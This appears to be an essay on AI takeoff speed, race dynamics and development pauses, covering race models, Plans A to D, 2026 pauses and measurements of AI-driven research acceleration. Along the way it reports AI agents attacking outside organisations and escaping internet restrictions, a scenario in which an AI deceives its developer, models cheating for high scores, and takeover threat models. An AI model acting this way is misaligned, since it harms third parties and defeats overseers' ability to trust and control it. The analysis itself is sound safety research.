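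If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team weighs a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. Against that, the team loses ε of its chance of success in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = µ / (*en*)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then cut safety most, because they need the advantage.

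With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only their own | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everybody's | 42 percent | 67 percent |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. When capabilities are public, the risk rises because the best team's average lead over the second-best is µ/(*n* + 1) with *n* teams, so going from two teams to five halves it. Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 percent to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

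In the table, information raises the risk because a team that sees a close rival, or learns that it is weak itself, has a reason to cut corners. But the order of the last two rows can reverse. Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. They also warned that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. The added risk from information is therefore a weak argument against inspections, since an agreement might let teams leave the equilibrium altogether.

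The model doesn't represent time. Teams choose their safety level once, and each unit of safety always reduces their speed by one unit. Real developers can pause, watch their rivals and change their minds.

All the teams in the model also agree on how bad a disaster would be. A later model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, drops this assumption for a race between two players. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four possible situations: both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake.

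The column argues that Amodei's plan for slowing AI assumes this last situation. In the model, a laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. Evidence of danger might have that effect, but cutting the laggard's supply of chips doesn't. The column therefore criticises Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing information on AI incidents with China. But chip controls can still help a leader that expects the laggard to keep sprinting, because a laggard with fewer chips takes longer to arrive, which lets the leader wait longer.

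### Plans A to D

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, has put rough lengths of time on these possibilities. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much political will they need and how much time they provide:

| Plan | Who makes time for safety | How much time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
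| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company, by spending its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Little or none |

A company could have a nine-month lead and still be in Plan D if its management refused to use any of it to slow down. In *the current bottleneck is political will not research*, Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and about 7 percent under Plan A. These are one researcher's guesses, and they don't separate the effect of extra time from everything else that a strong international agreement would change.

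The roadmap covers Plan C and assumes that the leading company is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to make large sacrifices. Its main question is when to use that lead. It advises the company to keep going until its AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, then stop making it more capable. The company would spend most of its lead making that AI trustworthy before handing the work over to it. It should save a few weeks or months of the lead, because the AI will also need time to train its successors carefully.

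A late pause allows more safety work because the AI does much of it. If AI made safety researchers three times as productive, six months would yield eighteen months' worth of work. But the company has to reach that point without losing control of its AI. Under the roadmap, the company would stop earlier if its safeguards stopped working, or if its lead was long enough for two pauses. Going further before stopping might not help, because safety work would still be limited by how fast people can check the AI's research.

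Even a leader that follows this advice may fail. The two people who devised the roadmap say an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, because a few months may not be enough. They also consider having a company stop and fall behind. It could then put all its resources into safety research, share its findings with the new leader, and show governments that its warnings were sincere. But they doubt that chief executives would agree to this, and the new leader might ignore the research.

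In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a leading American company that is only a few months ahead of a Chinese project as superintelligence approaches. The company sees warning signs that its newest AI is misaligned, and a small committee has to decide whether to go on. Kokotajlo and Lifland first wrote an ending in which the race continues, then a more hopeful one from roughly the same starting point.

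In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to hold back. The company restricts the suspect AI, brings in outside researchers and confirms that the AI has been deceiving it. It then shuts the AI down and trains a replacement whose reasoning people can follow. The company uses its lead to do this work, and the US government helps it stay ahead during the delay by transferring computing power from its American rivals.

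Both endings start with roughly the same lead, so the difference between them comes from the leader's willingness to use it. But Kokotajlo and Lifland set out to write a hopeful ending, so we can't infer from the story how often a few months would be enough.

### Pausing only when ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that its models need. The company had pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it revised the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

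A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a 2026 LessWrong post by StanislavKrym, explained why a worried company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose the company thinks things will go well with probability 80 percent if it builds powerful AI first, and 60 percent if somebody else does. By its own estimate, stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, because somebody else would build it first.

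A delay can still be worthwhile on those figures. Suppose it would raise the company's own chance of a good outcome from 80 to 85 percent, but the company would lose first place with probability *q*. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 85 − 25*q* percent, which is higher than 80 as long as *q* is below one in five. A company with a comfortable lead can meet that condition, but one that is level with a rival probably can't.

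Every contender can make the same calculation with itself as the 80 percent company. If they are equally advanced and all follow Anthropic's rule, none of them will pause, however worried they are. The rule also gives a worried company a reason to speed up now so that it can slow down later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits to a similar tension. He wants Anthropic's safety practices to spread to its competitors, which works best when Anthropic leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field.

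### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses that developers announced in the summer of 2026 followed accidents. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After its models broke into outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped more of its work after another agent got around its internet restrictions.

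All of these pauses were much shorter than the two to nine months of Plan C, and the companies were reacting to failures rather than stopping at a level of capability they had chosen beforehand. The pauses do show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks without any obvious loss of position, though it helped that competitors were stopping too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting more time. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and he feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. His plan lets training continue but gives companies time to align and safeguard their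 models while outside evaluators check that they do.

In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. This went beyond what its revised policy seemed to require. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

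Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, the delay would use up almost half its lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, the six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a three-month delay would have a year earlier.

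The actual delay may be shorter. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. A commenter under the LessWrong post thought that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, the gap between the two companies hardly changed, though both lost some of their lead over China.

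Anthropic is also using part of the delay to protect its lead. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capability to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are to follow, UA.News reports. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If this work prevents a theft, the delay will have added more slack than it used up.

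But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, says that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. A reader on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Still, Tech Trenches believes there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

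The same critic contrasts this with Anthropic's decision to hold back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei later said the decision had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. But a developer can keep using a finished model to build the next one while withholding it from the public, whereas a delay in training slows the takeoff inside the company.

### Who could provide a year or two?

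Amodei's "extra year or two" is longer than any of the leads he describes. An American company that waited a year would probably fall behind its American rivals. If all American companies waited two years, Chinese developers 6 to 12 months behind could overtake them.

Anthropic's 14-day wait, which doesn't apply to safety work, binds only Anthropic, so over several generations of models it could use up the company's lead over its American competitors. Legislation could remove this problem by binding those competitors too. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Over ten generations, that would add 20 to 30 months of delay without changing the order among the companies that obey it.

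It would still let Chinese developers catch up if they kept working at full speed. A lead of 6 to 12 months would cover only two to six of those waits. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against theft and distillation, and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. If such measures produced the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for, the United States could just about fit in his extra year or two, but would have little lead left.

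The United States may already have more room for delay than that. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead over China is larger than Amodei says, particularly if the question is whether Chinese developers would push the frontier far beyond American models after catching up with them. Developers who mainly copy may slow down once they have nothing left to copy, as in the roadmap's case of leaked models.

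A joint slowdown would not use up the leader's lead. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposed verified agreement between the United States, China and other major powers that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This is roughly Greenblatt's Plan A. A country would not need a lead to take part, but it would need to know that the others were keeping to the agreement.

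The New Indian Express column compares this with arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. Later missile treaties set limits that satellites could check. But a data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside the companies and giving them the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to do so, but thezvi says that neither has fully given evaluators that level of access, partly to protect trade secrets.

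## Has AI progress so far been a slow takeoff?

Outside evaluators can also measure how fast AI is advancing. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, and their findings bear on whether the long-debated takeoff has begun and which side predicted it correctly. People looking at the same evidence still disagree about whether takeoff is slow or fast because they have different variables in mind.

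### Two answers on LessWrong

In the 2024 discussion of Raemon's complaint about the term "slow takeoff", one participant wrote that the slow takeoff view had largely won the debate. The participant argued that AI was already helping to build AI, for instance by generating training data, and couldn't imagine progress suddenly exploding when AI went from doing 99.99 percent of the work to doing all of it.

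Someone replied that proponents of a fast takeoff had never made strong predictions about this stage, and expected sudden gains only once AI could do AI research by itself. This person was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been so far, but was still open to betting at two to one that Christiano's forecast about world output would be wrong. Another participant thought events had already departed from what most people imagined in 2010, because AI would clearly have a significant presence in the world before it began to improve itself.

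In a separate discussion in 2025, a commenter argued that if a takeoff had begun or was about to, Christiano should call it fast by his own account. Christiano had expected weaker AI to push growth to perhaps 50 percent a year before AI could double the economy in a year, and the world plainly hadn't changed that much. The commenter didn't think a takeoff had begun or was about to. The other person in the discussion thought it had begun, because AI short of AGI was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive.

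The participant who said in 2024 that the slow side had won and the 2025 commenter could both be right, because the first was talking mostly about continuity and the second about duration, measured by output.

### What the economy shows

AI's measured contribution to output is still small compared with its measured abilities, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

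Those figures make a slow takeoff look less likely under Kokotajlo's old calculation, which requires world output to double between 2025 and 2028. After growth of about 3 percent in each of 2025 and 2026, output would have to grow by about 37 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. A slow takeoff by Christiano's test is still possible, but an early one would now require two years of extraordinary growth.

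Kokotajlo thinks economic output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but with different delays, and he sees no reason to expect them to happen at the same time.

Speeding up the whole economy could take years, because it means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. An AI, or people using one, might win a political struggle faster than that. Automating most jobs also requires AI that is cheaper than workers, whereas a single system that cost a million dollars a day could still be the power behind a political faction. Such a system might need only to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked, which many respected people would already be saying. Growth might then jump from 3 percent a year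 to 300 percent, with no period of 30 percent growth in between.

Kokotajlo offered European colonisation as a precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't visibly accelerate until much later. A commenter answered that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by then. The United Kingdom's population, for example, grew by about 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times its rate over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

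The output test can also classify a fast takeoff as slow. Kokotajlo imagined a government that requisitions the main computing centres and builds a human-level AI costing $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test, although people had hardly any time to react.

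Kokotajlo preferred to call a takeoff slower the more it involves small failures people can learn from, widespread alarm, a variety of AI systems, several contenders and a world already made strange by new technology. That definition captures more of what matters for safety, but it again uses one word for several variables. He is right on the narrower point that flat economic output shows AI hasn't yet transformed the economy but is weak evidence of how close AI is to being dangerous.

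### Is capability still on trend?

Epoch's Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is only about a sixth faster.

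Inside Anthropic the change looks much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), citing METR's study, reports that progress on the company's benchmark index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR itself estimates that the pace has doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that the index counts tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

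Unreleased models explain part of the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI), thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace was unchanged apart from one step up at Anthropic's Mythos. The blogger thinks this reading no longer works once internal models are included. Even if the step was real, a jump worth a year of progress would fall far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. A doubled pace would depart from a steady exponential, but it would fit a trend that was already accelerating.

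METR's other measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives roughly 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024 and 6 hours for 2025. The horizon therefore grew eightfold, tenfold and ninefold in successive years, which is very steady for technological progress.

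But those equal steps may not have been equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If that is right, AI improved faster in 2025 than in 2024, even though the trend line looks steady.

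The newest measurements are also the least certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent reliability, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon was about 70 minutes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found the model slightly above the trend at 50 percent reliability and roughly on it at 80 percent. The 95 percent interval is consistent with both an acceleration and an unchanged trend.

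Changing the test also changes the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131 for the same models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

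*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents new METR measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

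### Why a benchmark can seem to jump

Progress looks much faster on single benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best score rose from 0.5 percent around its release in March 2026 to 30 percent in July and 63 percent in early September.

A score with a floor and a ceiling can rise like this while ability grows steadily. Suppose a model's ability increases by the same amount every quarter, and a standard logistic curve converts its ability into the share of a test's tasks that it solves:

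| Quarter | Ability compared with the test's difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 1 percent |
| 2 | −3 | 5 percent |
| 3 | −1 | 27 percent |
| 4 | +1 | 73 percent |
| 5 | +3 | 95 percent |
| 6 | +5 | 99 percent |

The raw ARC-AGI-3 scores look like no progress for two quarters, then a sudden jump, then a stall. Converting them into odds removes the floor and ceiling and shows steadier growth. The odds of solving a task rose from 1 in 200 to about 3 to 7, and then to about 5 to 3, roughly tripling every month in both periods. However, three scores from different models can't establish a trend, and the test was created in March, so there was no earlier trend to break.

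The score also depends on the software around the model. On the same day in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 percent in one that used OpenAI's memory-handling features. Errors in a test also start to matter when scores are near the maximum. Clark notes that about 6 percent of the labels in a well-known set of test images are wrong or ambiguous.

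A measure without a ceiling is more informative. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up was 2.9-fold in May 2025, 16.5-fold in November, 30-fold in February 2026 and 52-fold in April. It therefore grew by 34, 22 and 32 percent a month over the three intervals. The last interval ends with Mythos, which looks like a jump to people who see only public models, but growth on this task was between the rates of the two earlier intervals.

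### How much AI research does AI do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, do the company's real research work. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

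These figures are much lower than METR's. An agent that fails more than half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks is well short of a 12-hour horizon. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically scored tests favour neat problems over messy real work. He also finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. METR states on its tracker that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

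Even so, the same figures show quick improvement. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of the tasks they could handle at equal reliability more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI acknowledges that some of that may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work vary even more widely. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. In May METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a small and loosely worded staff survey. Experiments can instead underestimate the speed-up. When METR (2026) tried to measure it among software developers, those who expected the most from AI tended to stay out, or to withhold the tasks where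 it would help most, so the result was probably too low.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a best estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the company's recent acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in compute isn't the cause. But readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR says it found most informative. Anthropic said the deleted details could help other developers speed up.

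### Does the feedback sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process, because developers also keep adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would still accelerate if those other inputs stopped growing. By their condition, it would if

*r* × *e* × *k* > 1

Here *r* is the return to software research, as in Forethought's model. The paper sets it at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. *k* is how strongly efficiency raises capability. It is about 6.5 according to data from Epoch, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the capability index. *e* is how much each extra point raises research effort, and the condition holds if it is above about 0.15, or 15 percent.

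At that rate, seven points would nearly triple research effort, which is about the increase needed to triple efficiency again. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, researchers would have had to become about nine times as productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey, which is 9 percent per point, and even that figure is too high according to the paper. Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent per point.

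So the feedback probably wasn't self-sustaining over that period. But the calculation averages over 16 points, and the later ones probably helped research more than the early ones. It also predates METR's report on Anthropic. In notes METR (2026) published about the paper, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be short-lived. Suppose training a model needs two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45 percent, and making it free would cut only another 5 percentage points. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI learned to improve the other kind.

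The paper also describes an acceleration limited to narrow abilities, in which AI becomes extremely good at work that a computer can check, such as making algorithms faster, without getting much better at most of what the economy needs. Scores on many benchmarks would then rise sharply while economic output hardly changed. The readings from 2026 look somewhat like this, but slow adoption would produce the same pattern.

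### Progress in physical technology

Cotra's yardstick counts how many years of ordinary progress physical technology makes in each calendar year once AI has automated scientists' intellectual work. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she illustrates three views, all assuming that this automation happens in mid-2028:

- On the fast view, AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology changes little in the meantime. Then inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or even days.
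- On the slow view, the feedback loop also has to run through chips, machines and factories, so progress builds up more gradually and people see physical signs of it before AI can replace scientists completely. Even so, the world becomes unrecognisable within years.
- Sceptics expect no takeoff. Automated science might go modestly faster, or merely keep up the old pace where it would otherwise have slowed.

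She gave all three the same date so that they would differ only in what comes after. She adds in a footnote that, in practice, a slower takeoff probably goes with a later arrival of automated science. This agrees with Forethought's expectation and Kokotajlo's reasoning. She also thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder kind of AGI, and so expect a longer gap before superintelligence.

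Her yardstick avoids some of the complications of measuring output, but it can't be applied until AI can do all of that scientific work. Before then, only the slow view predicts visible physical changes. If automated science looked close and factories and laboratories were still working at their usual pace, the slow view would become less plausible relative to the other two. The graphs for those two look alike until the automation happens.

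### Has it started?

If a takeoff starts when AI can do most of the work of AI research, evidence from November 2026 suggests it hadn't started at OpenAI. The company's researchers said the key ideas behind its recent Astra models came mostly from people, although some pretraining researchers had developed solutions with an AI agent. People at Anthropic told METR that research there advances mainly with AI's help, and that AI has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

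Takeoff may start soon, however. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this finding. Clark thinks there is a more than 60 percent chance that an AI will be able to build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Forecasters have also recently underestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, thezvi reports.

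The record so far therefore gives the most evidence about continuity, since it shows a steep and largely unbroken trend, and some evidence about the arrival date. It can't yet show how long a takeoff lasts. The disagreements in 2008 and 2018 were mainly about what happens after AI takes over AI research, which nobody has seen happen. The number of contenders and the leader's slack also depend on that period, and the leads of 2026 show only where developers would stand at its start.

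## Which variable carries the case that slow takeoff is safer, or more dangerous?

AI has not yet taken over the work of AI research, so arguments that a slow takeoff is safer, or more dangerous, rest on expectations about how that period will go. Each argument usually depends on one or two of the five variables, so it may fail if a takeoff is slow in some other sense, for example if it lasts ten years but has only one developer near the front.

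### More time to work on the problem

Cotton-Barratt and Ord base most of their case for a slow takeoff on duration, since extra time would allow better-aimed research and let public concern grow. They think support for AI safety could match or exceed support for climate change work, because people would see the danger as imminent. They admit that extra people can't fully replace extra years, since some research has to happen in sequence. But they think the extra work would outweigh this limit, and a longer takeoff also leaves more time for sequential research.

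The extra researchers help only if the takeoff lasts longer than it takes to recruit and train them. Suppose concern needs a year to spread, and new researchers then need a year of training before they are useful. An eighteen-month takeoff would end before any had started work, while a four-year takeoff would leave them two years. The guess that safety work could grow a hundredfold or more therefore assumes a long takeoff.

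Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argues that takeoff speed affects who does the alignment research. In a fast takeoff, he says, the risk of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people already worried about it have to do most of the work. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear earlier, in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and AI companies work on them as part of their normal business. He thinks those already worried should then look for the parts of the problem that industry will neglect.

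Shlegeris's example is using existing AI systems to help judge the answers of new ones. Alignment researchers had written about such methods for years, and he came to think that developers would obviously use simple versions of them anyway. He was less sure that they would push the methods as far as possible. In a slow takeoff, the worried researchers have far more colleagues, but they also depend on those colleagues to be careful enough and plan far enough ahead.

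Shlegeris calls a takeoff slow if AI is already very important before anyone builds AGI, which is closer to continuity than to duration. If AI jumped from a curiosity to AGI and then took ten years to reach superintelligence, researchers would have plenty of time, but they would first face the alignment problem in a system already as capable as they were. By 2026 developers had seen models cheat for high scores and attack other companies' computers, and had their own staff working on such faults. This matches what Shlegeris expected before a slow takeoff, but it doesn't tell us how long the takeoff will last.

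Steven Byrnes, who expects a late and abrupt takeoff, has argued that even a slow one might not be long enough. He was replying to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world* (Addison, 2021). Byrnes compared the length of the takeoff with the time it takes to solve the alignment problem, and said we know neither. Once the problem is solved, everyone who can build powerful AI still has to accept and use the solution, which could add years or decades. He would be content with a takeoff of 100 years. Ten years might be enough if the solution were simple, cheap and easy to explain.

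Shlegeris's readers disagreed about how quickly such agreement could come. One noted that biologists and geologists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics, though mathematicians often accept a new proof within months. Another pointed to bias in machine learning, which researchers and policymakers came to treat as a serious problem in about five years. The first reader replied that it is much easier to agree that a problem is important than to agree on what to do about it, and saw nothing for bias comparable to the legal standards that all bridge builders follow.

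Extra time may improve safety only if there is enough of it to finish the work. If making AI safe takes six years and half a solution is worthless, extending a takeoff from one year to five doesn't help, but extending it from five years to seven leaves enough time to finish. If partial solutions help, every extra month is worth something. People who agree about how long a takeoff will last can still disagree about whether a longer one would be much safer, because they disagree about how much work is needed.

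Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that anyone who can influence the speed of a takeoff should try to slow it down, but that safety researchers working today should mostly prepare for a fast one. A slow takeoff would bring in many researchers later, so one more now would make little difference. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to neglecting the slow case, because people will gain from a slow takeoff only if their institutions are competent enough to notice problems and act on them, and somebody has to build that competence in advance.

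Cotton-Barratt and Ord's most surprising suggestion is that researchers should perhaps prefer AI modelled on the brain. Safety researchers had argued against building it because its workings would be hard to understand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that such an AI might also find it hard to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They think a slow takeoff may be so much better that the extra time would be worth having even if the system were harder to control. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to take off very abruptly. If he is right, choosing it would make the system harder to control without gaining any time.

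### More time in danger

A longer takeoff also lengthens the period in which dangerous AI exists and nobody has fully secured it. The forum post describes how this could go wrong even if the first superhuman AI turned out well. An AI that respects human independence might not stop other people from building an unsafe one, and people might change the goals of an AI that was working properly. Both dangers grow with the number of years people spend building and modifying AI.

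Whether a longer takeoff raises the total risk depends on where the risk comes from. The table compares three assumptions for a takeoff of ten doublings in ability:

| Length of takeoff | 2 percent risk of catastrophe every month | 2 percent risk at every doubling | Risk at every doubling falls as doublings take longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11 percent | 18 percent | 46 percent |
| 18 months | 30 percent | 18 percent | 18 percent |
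| 4 years | 62 percent | 18 percent | 7 percent |

The figures are invented. In the last column, the risk at each doubling is 2 percent in an eighteen-month takeoff. This risk is inversely proportional to the time each doubling takes, on the assumption that developers use that time to test and repair their systems.

The monthly risk applies best to dangers such as terrorists using an existing model to make a weapon, since they can try again every month. The risk at each doubling applies best to dangers from the new system itself, such as a fault that no earlier model had. A real takeoff would involve both, and slowing it down would increase the first kind of danger and reduce the second. The exposure argument is therefore a real objection to a long takeoff, but it is strongest for dangers that testing can't reduce.

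The argument that a short takeoff limits exposure also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. A short takeoff that ends in a safe superintelligence might protect people from later attempts to build an unsafe one. If the superintelligence is unsafe, a short takeoff only brings the catastrophe sooner. Someone who prefers a short takeoff for this reason therefore has to be fairly confident that the developer will make the superintelligence safe.

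It matters which months the takeoff gains, too. Late months teach researchers more about superintelligence than early ones, but they also add more danger.

The forum post's other objection is that a long takeoff could change the world so much that earlier plans become useless. AI might put many people out of work well before it surpasses everyone. Mass unemployment has often led to unrest, and the post mentions the Arab Spring uprisings of 2010 and 2011, which some people link to high youth unemployment. An organisation founded today to advise a ministry, or the ministry itself, might not survive until the dangerous period. The post suggests that general research would keep its value better than work on particular laws or institutions.

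This objection depends on more than duration. If a takeoff lasted five years inside laboratories while most people's jobs stayed much the same, plans would keep their value. The objection also concerns how to prepare rather than how likely a catastrophe is. People whose old plans have failed can make new ones during a long takeoff. In a short takeoff, old plans may still fit the world, but there is less time to carry them out.

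### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

The main argument from continuity is that developers can find a fault in one system and fix it in the next. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. When people find a new jailbreak, developers can patch the weakness in the next version. In a slow takeoff, they could keep doing this as models improved.

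The argument depends on each new model resembling the last one and on people knowing how to fix it. Continuity makes successive models similar, but Byrnes points out that you can have a piece of software, see that it isn't doing what you want, and still not know how to fix it.

Small steps may also add up to a large change. The forum post warns that a series of small steps, each with a small risk, isn't necessarily safer than one big leap, and that researchers don't know how much the first systems in a takeoff can teach them about the last. AI built before machine learning had quite different technical problems from AI built after it, so research on the earlier kind would have been a poor guide to the later kind, even if progress had been modest every year.

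One proponent of a fast takeoff used the Wright brothers to make a related point. The prototypes they built before their first powered aeroplane made no powered flights at all, rather than slightly slower ones. A historian can always find earlier machines that led up to the successful one, so apparently steady improvement doesn't prove that the builders learned about the later machine's problems from the earlier ones.

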